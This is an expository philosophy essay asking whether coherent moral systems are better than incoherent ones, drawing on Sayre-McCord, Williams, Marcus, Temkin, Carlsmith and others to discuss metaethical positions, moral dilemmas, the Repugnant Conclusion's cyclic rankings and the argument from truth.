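# Are coherent moral systems better than incoherent ones, and what does saying so presuppose?

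## The claim and the positions it divides

A moral system is a set of principles and judgements about what is right, wrong, better or worse. It may be the views a person would give if asked, or a theory that philosophers have worked out in print, such as utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much good as possible. A system is consistent when all its claims could be true together. People arguing about ethics, in universities and elsewhere, often assume that coherent moral systems are better than incoherent ones. They rely on this assumption, the ranking claim, far more often than they state it. The claim belongs partly to ethics and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

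On some accounts, coherence includes order among a person's preferences and mutual support among principles, as well as consistency. Below, "coherence" means consistency alone unless a richer sense is named.

### The claim at work

A reader of AskPhilosophers (2009), a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, had noticed that ethicists insist on logical coherence and could not see why. Peter Smith, one of the philosophers who replied, gave an example. Suppose someone thinks that killing humans is normally wrong, because it deprives them of the life ahead of them. The same person thinks that a woman may choose to have an abortion, at least early in pregnancy. A very young human in the womb has a long life ahead of it, so by the first view killing it is wrong and by the second it is not. Smith concluded that this person needs to revise one of the two views, or at least to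 spell both out carefully enough to remove the clash. (The word "normally" may leave some room.)

No premise of that argument states that abortion is wrong or that it is permissible. All the moral content comes from the person the argument is addressed to, which is why the form is so useful against an opponent. Because the person's two views clash, they cannot both be true, but it does not follow by logic alone that the person would do better to hold different ones. The argument needs the ranking claim to reach that conclusion.

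Arguments of this kind are common well beyond the abortion debate. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May describe "consistency reasoning" as one of three forms of moral reasoning that can change attitudes and behaviour, on matters such as charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. Someone using it typically compares two situations, such as the treatment of dogs and of pigs, and asks why a person who condemns cruelty in one case tolerates it in the other.

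*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* reports two online experiments, with 814 and 1,623 participants representative of the UK population, in which people spotted inconsistency in other people's moral judgements more readily than in their own. In the second experiment, which looked for an explanation, making participants answerable for their judgements had no effect, though it should weaken any self-serving bias. Participants did spend longer on other people's judgements, but the extra time accounted for only a fraction of the gap. These results concern how people find contradictions, and an experiment of this sort could not settle whether a contradiction is a defect.

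Philosophers make the same demand of whole theories. In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) lists Kant, Mill, Hare and Rawls among those who have held that an acceptable moral theory must be coherent. He also quotes the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who considered a conflict between principles "absolute proof" that at least one of them needs qualification.

The demand also has critics. *Prolife hypocrisy*, a paper in medical ethics, examines the common argument that opponents of abortion are inconsistent because they don't do what their beliefs would require, such as adopting frozen embryos or doing more to prevent miscarriages. The paper concludes that such arguments usually fail and would hardly matter if they succeeded. The inconsistency it discusses is mostly between belief and conduct, whereas Smith's example concerns two beliefs.

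### Three readings of the ranking claim

Someone who calls coherent moral systems better may mean any of three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

On the *threshold reading*, a set of moral views must be coherent to count as a moral system at all. Sayre-McCord reports that many philosophers have taken coherence to separate real theories from mere collections of principles and lists of commands. Taken literally, this means there are no incoherent moral systems, so none can be ranked below coherent ones. The person in Smith's example would have a number of moral opinions but no moral system until she sorted them out.

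The *pro tanto reading* is more modest. A pro tanto consideration counts in favour of something but can be outweighed. If two moral systems are alike in every other respect, the coherent one is better; if they differ in other respects too, the incoherent one may be better overall. Zhao describes a weighing of this kind in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*. He lists consistency, simplicity and explanatory depth among the "theoretical virtues" that philosophers want in a moral theory, and he weighs those virtues against fit, meaning how well a theory agrees with the moral judgements people hold before they start theorising. Philosophers disagree about how much fit to give up for the other virtues. Utilitarians accept a poor fit for the sake of a single principle, while W. D. Ross, who recognised several kinds of duty with nothing deeper to unite them, stayed much closer to common opinion.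 On the pro tanto reading, Smith's person has a reason to revise her views, but she may find that every available revision is worse than the contradiction and leave them as they are.

On the *strict reading*, every coherent system is better, all things considered, than every incoherent one. A single contradiction would make a system worse than any coherent one, however sensible the rest of it is. Any change that made her views coherent would then be an improvement for Smith's person, whether she gave up her belief in a right to abortion, gave up the view that killing is wrong, or traded her whole outlook for a consistent system that she now finds monstrous.

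Sayre-McCord describes a view close to the strict reading, which he calls the coherence model and attributes to Ronald Dworkin and John Rawls. It says people should act on the best coherent theory they have, even where its results seem wrong to them, until a better coherent theory turns up. But this model favours only the *best* coherent theory over the incoherent ones, while the strict reading places even the worst coherent system above the best incoherent one. Sayre-McCord remarks in a footnote that it is unclear what the coherence model demands when the best coherent theory available is terrible. The strict reading clearly ranks that theory above any incoherent one.

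The strict reading implies the pro tanto verdict that, between two systems that are otherwise alike, the coherent one is better. That verdict does not imply the strict reading, but in an argument it is easy to move from one to the other without noticing. "Your view contradicts itself and mine doesn't, so mine is better" requires either the strict reading or a further reason to think the two views are equal in every other respect.

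One can also aim at coherence without accepting any of this. Sayre-McCord treats coherence as a regulative ideal, a goal that guides inquiry without being a test that every interim result must pass, and he denies that a theory is better because it is coherent. He uses "coherence" in a rich sense that requires consistency, a path of justification linking all of a theory's principles, and an answer to every moral question the theory recognises as legitimate. He does, however, require plain consistency of the theories people act on. So he rejects the ranking claim in the rich sense of "coherent" but accepts something near it in the thin sense. A bolder position, which he calls the natural model and associates with Thomas Nagel, imposes no structure in advance. On this model, if our moral intuitions rest on inconsistent principles, we should conclude that morality itself is inconsistent.

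### Two challenges

The AskPhilosophers reader was puzzled because a scientist describing how something works needs a coherent description, but ethics, the reader presumed, has no objectively right or wrong answers. In one reply, Eric Silverman disputed that premise, saying that most ethicists still think there is something close to objectively right answers. In another, Smith left the premise unchallenged but argued that it didn't matter, because even someone who thinks morality is merely subjective has reason to want coherent views.

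Those replies disagree about whether accepting the ranking claim means accepting that there are moral truths for a system to get right, and this disagreement is the first challenge to the claim. Zhao quotes Jonathan Bennett, who says that people who believe in such truths can easily explain what is bad about inconsistency: "If a morality is inconsistent then it is not true." Bennett adds that everyone else needs a different explanation. Zhao observes that many moral philosophers build their theories on the assumption that the ranking claim has no consequences for metaethics, and he thinks they are mistaken.

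A second challenge comes from an invented opponent who holds the paperclip view, which is that only paperclips matter, so one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more of them. (The example is adapted from the paperclip maximizer in writing on artificial intelligence, an imagined agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, whether or not it makes any moral claim.) She can be perfectly consistent, and most people are not, so anyone who praises coherence needs a reply to her.

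### The metaethical positions

Whether the ranking claim presupposes realism depends on what realism is. The main positions are easiest to tell apart by their accounts of the sentence "torture is wrong".

**Moral realism.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Realists hold that both claims purport to report a fact and are true if things are as reported, and that some moral claims are true. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, likewise defines realism as the view that people who make moral judgements are trying to report moral facts and that there are such facts to report. For a realist, "torture is wrong" correctly attributes something to torture.

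**Robust realism.** This stronger view adds that moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Dancy (2011) says in *Moral realism* that agreeing that an action is right no more makes it right than agreeing that a bomb is safe makes it safe. On this view, torture would be wrong even if everyone had thought it over and approved.

**Expressivism.** Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes or plans, whereas realists think they express beliefs about moral facts. In A. J. Ayer's early and blunt version, "stealing money is wrong" amounts to "stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. Likewise, "torture is wrong" expresses opposition to torture rather than reporting that the speaker opposes it. Such a report would be a factual claim about the speaker's psychology, and so true or false.

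**Error theorists** agree with realists about what moral sentences mean, but they think nothing has the moral properties those sentences ascribe. On this view, "Torture is wrong" ascribes wrongness to torture, and the sentence is untrue because nothing has that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this view to atheism. An atheist grants that "God exists" is an attempt to state a truth but thinks the attempt fails. An error theorist may still loathe torture as much as anyone.

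**Constructivism.** Constructivists hold that there are normative truths, and that they are true because they follow from the standpoint of beings who already value things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes versions that appeal to what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Christine Korsgaard, a leading constructivist, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, both in themselves and in others. If she is right, "torture is wrong" is true because a rule against torture follows from commitments that every valuing agent already has, including the torturer.

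The encyclopedia's entry on anti-realism gives the example of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anybody thinks but is worth $1,000 only because people value it as they do. Robust realists think wrongness is like the diamond's composition. Constructivists think it is more like the price, because it depends on beings who value things. Unlike a price, though, it need not change with majority opinion, since everyone might be wrong about what their own values imply.

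### Two uses of "realism"

Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a form of realism. The encyclopedia's anti-realism entry distinguishes "minimal" realism, which denies only error theory, expressivism and views related to expressivism, from robust realism. It reserves the word "realism" for the robust kind, so constructivists count as anti-realists. Zhao uses the word broadly, for any view on which there are moral truths in a demanding sense, including truths that depend on minds. The encyclopedia's realism entry also leans toward the broad use, noting that a test of mind-independence would rule out realism about psychology, since psychological facts depend on minds. Rawls, whose 1980 lectures brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory, presented the view as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. Korsgaard calls her view "procedural realism" because she holds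 that moral questions have answers only because there are correct procedures for reaching them.

From here on, *moral realism* is meant in the broad sense, as the view that some moral claims are true in more than the thin sense, in which calling a claim true only repeats it. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard will say "it is true that torture is wrong", but they mean only "torture is wrong", so they are not realists. *Moral anti-realism* is the denial of moral realism, and includes expressivism and error theory. A constructivist who holds that there are moral truths in the fuller sense is therefore a moral realist, though not a robust one.

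*Normative realism* is a separate position. It is realism about reasons and standards in general, including those for belief and rational choice. Someone could deny that there are any moral facts and still think it is a fact that people ought not to believe contradictions. That person might use "better" in the ranking claim to refer to a standard of good thinking, not a moral one.

Relativism does not belong to any one side of these divisions. A relativist holds that the truth of a moral claim varies from person to person or group to group, and, as the encyclopedia's anti-realism entry points out, that variation could be an objective feature of the universe. So the AskPhilosophers reader, who presumed that ethics has no objectively right answers, had not yet chosen a position. Ayer, Korsgaard and an error theorist could each accept some version of that presumption, but only Korsgaard would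 say that "torture is wrong" is true in more than the thin sense.

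## What makes a moral system incoherent

People who disagree about whether a claim like "torture is wrong" can be true may still agree that someone's moral views are incoherent, though they may mean different things by it. The person might hold claims that cannot all be true, accept duties that she cannot all fulfil, rank outcomes in a circle (A above B, B above C, and C above A), or hold principles that are unrelated to one another. Some of these faults are much more serious than others, and a reason to avoid one may not be a reason to avoid the rest.

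### Contradiction

A contradiction is a claim together with its denial. Hardly anyone asserts one outright. It is more common to hold several claims that each look right but cannot all be true. Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, gives an example that goes back to Peter Singer's work on famine:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
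2. It is permissible to buy the suit rather than spend the money on saving a distant child.
3. Nothing of moral significance separates the two cases.

Any two of these claims are compatible. Someone who accepts the first and second can say that distance matters. Someone who accepts the first and third can conclude that buying the suit is wrong. Someone who accepts the second and third can conclude that she is allowed to let the nearby child drown.

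Carlsmith suggests a more precise version of the third claim, that if the first claim is true, the second is false. Together with the first claim, this implies that buying the suit is not permissible, which is the negation of the second. Worsnip, in *Coherence*, calls two claims contradictory when one is the negation of the other, and calls a set of claims inconsistent when deductive logic rules out their all being true. The three claims are therefore inconsistent, but the contradiction appears only when someone works out what they imply, so a person can easily believe all three for years without noticing.

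Classical logic, the standard system in textbooks, attaches a drastic consequence to this sort of mistake, which is that any claim whatever follows from a contradiction. The triad is enough to prove that whistling is wrong:

1. It is permissible to buy the suit. (This is the second claim of the triad.)
2. It is not permissible to buy the suit. (This follows from the other two.)
3. Either it is permissible to buy the suit, or whistling is wrong. (This follows from step 1, because an either-or statement is true if one of its halves is.)
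4. Whistling is wrong. (By step 2 the first half of the either-or statement is false, so the second half must be true.)

The same steps would prove that whistling is a duty. Anyone who treated the triad as a theory and accepted everything that follows from it would have to regard every act as both forbidden and permitted. Sayre-McCord points out that an inconsistent theory is therefore incompatible with every other theory, including the correct one, if there is one.

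Yet nobody who holds the triad goes on to condemn whistling, partly because the derivation relies on a claim at step 3 and on its denial at step 4. If a woman accepts the either-or statement only because she thinks she may buy the suit, she should not rely on it once she has concluded that she may not. She will ask which of her views was mistaken. Logic determines what follows from a set of claims, but a person who sees what follows from her beliefs can give one of them up.

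Even if a person's beliefs are consistent, she doesn't have to believe everything they imply to be coherent. Philosophers often explain this by saying that nobody needs to clutter her mind with trivial consequences. Fullhart and Martinez (2023) argue instead, in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, that failing to draw a conclusion is incoherent only for someone who cares whether it is true. People also keep conflicting views apart. They think about drowning children when they are near ponds and about suits when they are in shops, but seldom about both at once. Sayre-McCord cites work by Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom that makes inconsistent theories somewhat comprehensible, but only by keeping the conflicting parts separate in this way.

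Some logicians go further and reject the derivation itself. In paraconsistent logics, step 4 usually fails, because if a claim could be both true and false, a true either-or statement with one false half would not guarantee that the other half is true.

The derivation therefore supports the ranking claim less than it first seems to. It shows that a contradictory theory is useless to anyone who accepts all its consequences. Real people don't accept all the consequences of their views, and they mostly run into trouble when the conflicting views apply to the same decision. For holders of the triad, this happens when they have money to spend and are considering whether to give it to charity.

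Some inconsistency may be reasonable. Suppose a woman has 500 moral opinions, each 99% likely to be right and independent of the others. The chance that all 500 are right is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%, so she should believe that at least one of them is mistaken. But that belief and the 500 opinions cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after authors who stand by every sentence in a book but apologise in the preface for the errors it must contain. Worsnip reports that philosophers still disagree about whether inconsistent beliefs are always irrational. Neta, in *Coherence*, counts the apologetic author as incoherent, but allows that people can coherently be very confident of each claim in an inconsistent set as long as they don't outright believe them all. Someone facing the drowning-child triad knows that the mistake is among three claims, whereas the woman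 has no idea which of her 500 opinions to drop.

A second way for a moral system to go wrong is to contain instructions that nobody can follow. Many moral claims are instructions about what to do, and although people can hold inconsistent beliefs, they cannot carry out inconsistent instructions. Carlsmith restates the triad as a policy: blame those who let nearby children drown, don't blame those who buy suits, and either blame both groups or blame neither. Nobody can carry out that policy, however little they care about consistency.

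### Conflicting duties

In Greek legend, King Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. As a commander he seems obliged to do it, and as a father he seems obliged not to. Fives (2024), in a paper on the philosopher Bernard Williams, explains how some moral philosophers reach the conclusion that such a conflict is impossible. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

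1. Agamemnon ought to sacrifice his daughter.
2. Agamemnon ought to spare his daughter.
3. He cannot do both.
4. If a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, that person ought to do both. (This is the *agglomeration principle*.)
5. So Agamemnon ought both to sacrifice his daughter and to spare her.
6. If a person ought to do something, that person can do it. (Philosophers call this principle "ought implies can".)
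7. So Agamemnon can do both, which contradicts step 3.

Philosophers who accept both principles conclude that one of Agamemnon's duties was not a real duty, or at least that the other cancelled it. Many ordinary conflicts look like this. Someone who promised to meet a friend for lunch and then stops to help at a car crash had a pro tanto duty to be at lunch, but most people would say that, all things considered, she ought to help. There is no contradiction, because she never had two final duties. Agamemnon's case is harder because it is much less clear that either duty cancels the other.

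As Fives notes, Williams conceded that moral conflicts are inconsistent if "ought" implies "can" and agglomeration also holds. He rejected agglomeration, the principle that if someone ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both. Williams observed that it might be desirable for a man to marry Susan and desirable for him to marry Joan, but not desirable for him to marry both, and he saw no obvious reason why "ought" must work differently. In *Ethical consistency* (1965) he also compared moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Someone whose beliefs conflict has reason to think that one is false, and nothing of it need remain once he gives it up, whereas someone whose desires conflict can satisfy one and still regret not satisfying the other. Williams thought that duties are more like desires. Agamemnon, for example, may do what he judges best and still have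 wronged his daughter.

Rejecting agglomeration altogether creates a problem. A parent who ought to feed the baby and ought to lock the front door surely ought to do both, but this doesn't follow without some version of agglomeration. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen agrees with Williams that moral conflicts are possible but thinks his solution is too crude. Beirlaen uses "ought implies can" to restrict agglomeration, so that duties combine only when they can be fulfilled together. The parent then ought to do both things, while Agamemnon has two duties but no duty to fulfil both. A defender of dilemmas could instead keep agglomeration and drop "ought implies can", but then Agamemnon would have a duty that no one could fulfil.

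A contradiction can also be derived more directly, and Williams's move does not block it. Sparing his daughter means not sacrificing her, so by step 2 Agamemnon ought not to sacrifice her. Standard versions of deontic logic, the logic of "ought" and "may", include a rule that if a person ought not to do something, it is false that the person ought to do it. By that rule it is false that Agamemnon ought to sacrifice his daughter, which contradicts step 1. Anyone who believes in dilemmas therefore has to reject this rule too. Sayre-McCord notes that conflicting directives are contradictory in standard deontic logic, but not if the logic is suitably adjusted.

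In her 1980 paper *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency*, the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a test of consistency for rules, as opposed to statements. A set of rules is consistent, she argued, if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. She illustrated this with a card game in which two players each turn up the top card of their half of the pack. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, the rules give opposite results and the game cannot continue. But a lucky shuffle could produce a whole game in which this never happens, so the rules pass Marcus's test. She thought the same of moral rules. "Keep your promises" and "protect your children" can both be obeyed in plenty of possible worlds, so she would attribute a conflict between them to bad luck rather than a flaw in the rules.

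Sayre-McCord's standard is much stricter than Marcus's, which requires only that the rules work in *some* possible world. Sayre-McCord counts a theory as consistent only if it would not generate conflicting directives in *any* possible world. A theory whose single principle is "always keep your promises" fails this standard, since a person can make two promises in good faith and then find that she can keep only one. If God had arranged the world so that such conflicts never occurred, he says, the theory would have a kind of practical consistency, but it would still be a failure, because the good fortune would come from outside it.

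Marcus's test seems too lenient. Patricia Marino's book on moral reasoning, as discussed in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a person who holds that we should provide equal resources for all children and also that we should provide more for our own. No parent can follow both principles. But in a world where nobody has children, nobody disobeys either of them, so they pass the test. A natural repair is to require a world in which the rules have something to apply to and people obey them all. "Keep your promises" still passes, because there could be a world full of promises that people can keep, but the two principles about children fail. This is roughly Marino's distinction between practical inconsistency, where principles conflict only in certain situations, and essential inconsistency, where they conflict by their nature.

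A dilemma, then, makes a moral system inconsistent only if the system also includes agglomeration and "ought implies can", or the rule that nobody ought to do what they ought not to do. Someone who believes in Agamemnon's dilemma can avoid contradiction by rejecting enough of these principles. Her system still has a practical defect, because Agamemnon does wrong whatever he does and gets no help in deciding. Marcus thought people should arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer conflicts arise, rather than revise the rules. They could, for instance, be careful about what they promise.

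### Rankings that run in a circle

Moral systems also rank outcomes as better or worse, and a ranking can be incoherent without containing a contradiction or a dilemma. The best-known examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In the three worlds below, a welfare level of 100 is an excellent life, and a level of 1 or 2 is a life barely worth living.

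| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 people at 101, and 1,000 others at 1 | 2,010 | about 1.99 |
| Z | 1,010 people at 2 | 2,020 | 2 |

A+ seems better than A. All ten original people are better off, and the thousand newcomers have lives barely worth living. Nobody in A+ has reason to complain that A didn't come about instead. Carlsmith, who borrows the argument from the philosopher Michael Huemer, calls the principle behind this judgment *Benign Addition*. A person can accept it without thinking that the extra lives make the world better, as long as she doesn't think they make it worse.

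Z seems better than A+. Both have the same number of people, but Z has a higher total, a slightly higher average and a perfectly equal distribution. The principle that an outcome with all three advantages is better is called *Non-anti-egalitarianism*, because someone who likes higher totals and averages would have to be against equality to reject it.

But A seems better than Z. A is a small community of people with wonderful lives. Z has a hundred times as many people, all with lives barely worth living. Z would still seem worse to most people even if the numbers were larger. Derek Parfit, who brought the problem to philosophers' attention, gave the name "the Repugnant Conclusion" to the claim that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

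So A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. These judgements are uncomfortable to hold together, but they don't contradict each other, because each is about a different pair of worlds. They lead to a contradiction only if we add *transitivity*, the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Transitivity implies that Z is better than A, which contradicts the third judgement because two things cannot each be better than the other. Carlsmith warns against confusing such a cycle with a direct inconsistency like "A is better than B, and A is not better than B". He points out that a person can act on the cycle by choosing A+ over A, Z over A+ and A over Z. It's less clear what she does when someone offers her all three, because whichever she picks, she thinks another is better.

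How bad this is depends on whether transitivity is part of what "better" means. If it is, the person with the cycle has contradicted herself after all, like someone who speaks of a married bachelor. Larry Temkin, the best-known critic of transitivity, thinks that what matters in comparing two outcomes can depend on which two they are. When we compare A with A+, it matters that the same ten people exist in both and do better in one, but when we compare A with Z, this no longer matters and we look to the quality of the lives instead. If Temkin is right, there is no reason to expect these comparisons to produce a single ranking from best to worst.

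Fullhart and Martinez try to show, without assuming a special rule against cyclic preferences, that it is incoherent to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They suggest that preferring one thing to another is, at least in part, believing that it is better. They then list the six orders in which three things could rank from best to worst, and observe that at least one of the three beliefs is false whichever order is true. Allowing ties doesn't change this result. But all six orders are transitive. Temkin would say that the list omits a further possibility, a circle in which each of the three things is better than the next, so Fullhart and Martinez are assuming transitivity.

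Giving up transitivity creates a further problem. Imagine two lotteries, each with a one-in-three chance of A, a one-in-three chance of A+ and a one-in-three chance of Z. Pair A+ in the first lottery with A in the second, Z with A+, and A with Z. The odds within each pair are equal, and on the cyclic ranking the first lottery's outcome is better in every pair, so the first lottery seems better. But the two lotteries offer the same outcomes at the same odds, so by this reasoning a lottery is better than itself. Carlsmith describes a similar clash, using a cycle among four kinds of fruit. Someone with cyclic rankings can avoid the clash by denying that a lottery is better when its outcomes are better pair by pair, but that principle is also very plausible, and Carlsmith expects they would have to give up plenty more like it.

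Carlsmith argues that the cycle doesn't depend on adding people to the world, because a similar one arises within a single life. Suppose a person could improve every moment of a splendid hundred-year life and also gain a billion years of mild contentment. That sounds like a benefit. Suppose she could then make the billion years slightly more pleasant by giving up nearly everything she loved in the first hundred. Her total and average wellbeing would both rise, yet many people would prefer the original hundred years. Whether a person contradicts herself by having these preferences is a separate question from whether they harm her, for example by leaving her open to a series of trades that takes her money and returns her to where she began.

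### Principles that do not support one another

Someone might have a moral system with three rules: tell the truth, be gentle with horses, and visit your grandparents' graves. She can follow all of them, and they don't contradict one another or produce a cycle. Some philosophers would call her system coherent, while others would say that three unrelated rules don't make a system.

Worsnip provides a useful way of describing the disagreement. Some clashes are *formal*, meaning that they come from a pattern, and anyone can recognise the pattern without knowing what the beliefs are about. Believing something and believing its negation is an example, and so is preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. On a *substantive* conception of coherence, by contrast, attitudes have to support one another, and one must know their content to tell whether they do. Worsnip's example is a cat with muddy paws. The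 belief that the cat has muddy paws fits well with the belief that it has been outside, and badly with the belief that it has stayed indoors, but no logical pattern makes this so. If there is a tub of mud in the kitchen, the bad fit disappears. (He draws a second distinction, between accounts that apply only to attitudes such as beliefs, intentions and preferences and accounts that also take in experiences and memories. It matters less for moral systems, which consist mostly of judgements and principles.)

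On Fullhart and Martinez's formal account, a set of attitudes is coherent when there is a logically possible world in which every one of them is satisfied and the person still has exactly those attitudes. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention when the person carries it out. The requirement that the person have exactly the same attitudes handles cases in which an attitude is missing. Suppose a man intends to officiate at a friend's wedding and believes he will not manage it unless he now intends to get ordained, but has no such intention. He is incoherent because in any world where his belief is true and he officiates, he also intends to get ordained, so his attitudes there are not the ones he actually has.

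This resembles Marcus's test for rules, since both depend on whether everything could work out together in some possible world. If both of Agamemnon's duties could be real, he can coherently believe that he has both, but he cannot coherently intend to fulfil both while knowing that he can't. The account also implies that someone accused of hypocrisy because she believes she ought to give to charity, but has no intention of giving, can be fully coherent, since her belief could be true while she remains as she is. Fullhart and Martinez are inclined to accept this result, but they note that some philosophers think believing one ought to do something always involves intending to do it. If they are right, someone who believed she ought to give and intended not to would have inconsistent intentions, and so would be incoherent.

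On this account, nothing is wrong with the three rules about truth, horses and graves. Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, think that such accounts leave out half of the subject. Just as a person who is not in pain is not necessarily enjoying herself, attitudes that don't clash do not necessarily fit together. It is coherent to believe that it is raining, that the streets get wet if it rains, and that the streets are wet. If the last belief is replaced with the belief that the streets are *not* wet, the set is incoherent. The beliefs that it is raining, that eggs break when dropped, and that Washington is the capital of the United States are neither coherent nor incoherent, because they are unrelated. Fogal and Risberg propose that attitudes are coherent when some of them support others, incoherent when some oppose others, and neutral when they do neither.

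By this standard the three rules are neutral. If the person who holds them explained that she tells the truth, spares horses and visits graves because she owes respect to anyone who has trusted her, the rules would begin to cohere. But the improvement is limited, because this kind of support can connect bad attitudes as easily as good ones. Fogal and Risberg give the example of someone who intends to cause himself pain, believes that to do so he must hurt someone else, and intends to hurt someone else. His attitudes fit together very well, but there may be no good reason for any of them.

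Sayre-McCord argues that only a theory with a single basic principle can be coherent in his rich sense, which requires all of a theory's principles to be linked. Suppose a theory has two basic principles, "keep your promises" and "relieve suffering", and a further rule that puts relieving suffering first when they conflict. If nothing justifies this rule or connects it to the principles it ranks, the theory's principles are not all linked. But if the rule explains why each principle matters and why one outranks the other, then it is the theory's only basic principle and the other two depend on it. This is why utilitarianism is Sayre-McCord's model of a coherent theory. Its one principle settles every conflict, justifies every lesser rule and answers every question, although perhaps not satisfactorily.

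He admits that there are trivial ways to meet part of the demand. Anyone can join a dozen unrelated principles with "and" and call the result one principle, leaving no other principles for it to be disconnected from. So counting principles is a poor way to tell whether a theory is coherent.

Sayre-McCord thinks that coherence in this rich sense is a sign of error. Two different theories that each answer every moral question must disagree somewhere, about what to do or about why. Nobody is likely to have found exactly the right theory, so any complete theory we have almost certainly conflicts with it. A consistent theory with gaps can be correct about everything it covers. This seems to me a fair warning about completeness but a weak argument for preferring theories with gaps. Most people who needed moral advice would choose a complete theory that is wrong in one case out of ten thousand over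 a theory that is silent about nine thousand of those cases, even if the second never conflicts with the right theory.

Marino objects to systematising for a different reason. In her view, the demand that moral principles form a unified system makes sense only if we assume there is ultimately one kind of value, and she thinks people value many different things. She asks instead for *case consistency*, which means judging similar cases alike unless one is prepared to defend a difference between them as morally relevant. A person may put honesty before loyalty in one situation and loyalty before honesty in another without having a general formula, provided she would judge similar situations the same way.

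Case consistency places some limits on what someone can say about the drowning child. Someone who rejects the third claim of the triad must say how the nearby child differs from the distant one. If she says the difference is distance, she must apply that answer to other cases. Suppose she is watching on a screen as a child drowns a thousand miles away, and she can open a lifeboat by pressing a button. If she thinks she must press it even if doing so ruins an expensive suit, distance was not the difference. She might then say that the nearby child has no other possible rescuer. She can give and test these answers without a complete theory of what people owe to strangers.

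The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries that this allows too much. Someone who sincerely holds that a lie on Tuesday differs morally from a lie on Wednesday, and applies this to every lie, is case-consistent. So is a committed racist who applies his distinctions carefully. Marino replies that every account of coherence rests on assumptions about which differences matter, that systematic theories are worse off because they allow only one standard of relevance, and that people who have to argue for their distinctions will rarely defend one as silly as the day of the week. The reviewer answers that a systematic view would at least make the Tuesday rule hard to fit with a person's other commitments. That is an advantage, but it depends on what those commitments are, and a racist's commitments may also form a system.

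Support among principles also comes in degrees, whereas a set of claims is either consistent or not. Neta points out that one set of attitudes can be more coherent than another even when neither is completely coherent, but he sees no reason to think that every pair of sets can be compared. If he is right, a ranking claim about mutual support would leave some pairs of moral systems unranked, even before considering their other merits. A person can also accept the ranking claim for one kind of incoherence and reject it for another, as Sayre-McCord does.

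| Kind of incoherence | Example | What the ranking claim would say |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The three claims about the drowning child | A system whose claims could all be true together is better than one whose claims could not. |
| Conflicting duties | Agamemnon's duties to his fleet and to his daughter | A system whose duties people can always fulfil is better than one that sometimes makes wrongdoing unavoidable. |
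| Cyclic ranking | A+ over A, Z over A+, and A over Z | A system that ranks outcomes without circles is better than one that ranks them in a circle. |
| Lack of mutual support | Separate rules about truth, horses and graves | A system whose principles support one another is better than one whose principles merely avoid clashing. |

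## The argument from truth

A moral realist can quickly defend part of the ranking claim. Contradictory claims cannot all be true, so a system that contradicts itself contains at least one falsehood. Anyone who wants their moral views to be true therefore has a reason to want them to be consistent. In a passage that Zhao quotes from *The Act Itself*, Bennett (1995) calls this the realist's easy answer and continues, "The non-realist, who denies that any morality can be true, must answer differently."

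Bennett (1993), himself a non-realist, says in *The Necessity of Moral Judgments* that moral judgements typically express the speaker's attitudes and often also work as injunctions, like "Don't do it!", which are neither true nor false. On his view, when one person calls an act wrong and another says there is nothing wrong with it, the conflict between their attitudes is what matters to us. He therefore could not object to a contradictory morality on the ground that one of its claims must be false.

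The realist's answer does not require robust realism, since constructivists can give it too if they hold that contradictory claims never both follow from the standpoint of beings who value things. But the answer requires moral truth to be free of contradiction, and Zhao assumes that reality in general is. Someone who accepts the natural model, on which morality itself may turn out to be inconsistent, would reject the premise that moral truth is free of contradiction.

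The argument applies directly only to contradictions. If Agamemnon has two duties that he cannot both fulfil, a system that includes both is accurate and a system without dilemmas is mistaken. If Temkin is right that A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, a system with a circular ranking may be accurate too. And separate rules about truth, horses and graves could all be true even if nothing connects them.

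### What a contradiction is evidence of

One moral system might contain 100 claims, 99 of them true. One of the true claims is that torturing animals for fun is wrong. The false claim is that there is nothing wrong with torturing cats for fun. A second system might contain 100 claims that there is nothing wrong with torturing a particular kind of animal for fun, each about a different kind. All 100 are false, but none conflicts with any other.

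Anyone who wants true moral beliefs should prefer the first system, even though it is inconsistent and the second is consistent. If a system counts as true only when everything in it is true, then neither system is true, and the second still has no advantage. The argument from truth therefore does not support the strict reading of the ranking claim, on which every coherent system is better than every incoherent one.

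The argument from truth gives some support to the pro tanto reading. A consistent system might be entirely true, whereas an inconsistent one cannot be, so consistency favours one system over another if they are otherwise alike. But this advantage may be small, because large systems are unlikely to be entirely true anyway. Someone with 500 independent opinions, each 99% likely to be right, should expect about five to be wrong. If she learns for certain that at least one is wrong, the expected number rises only to about 5.03.

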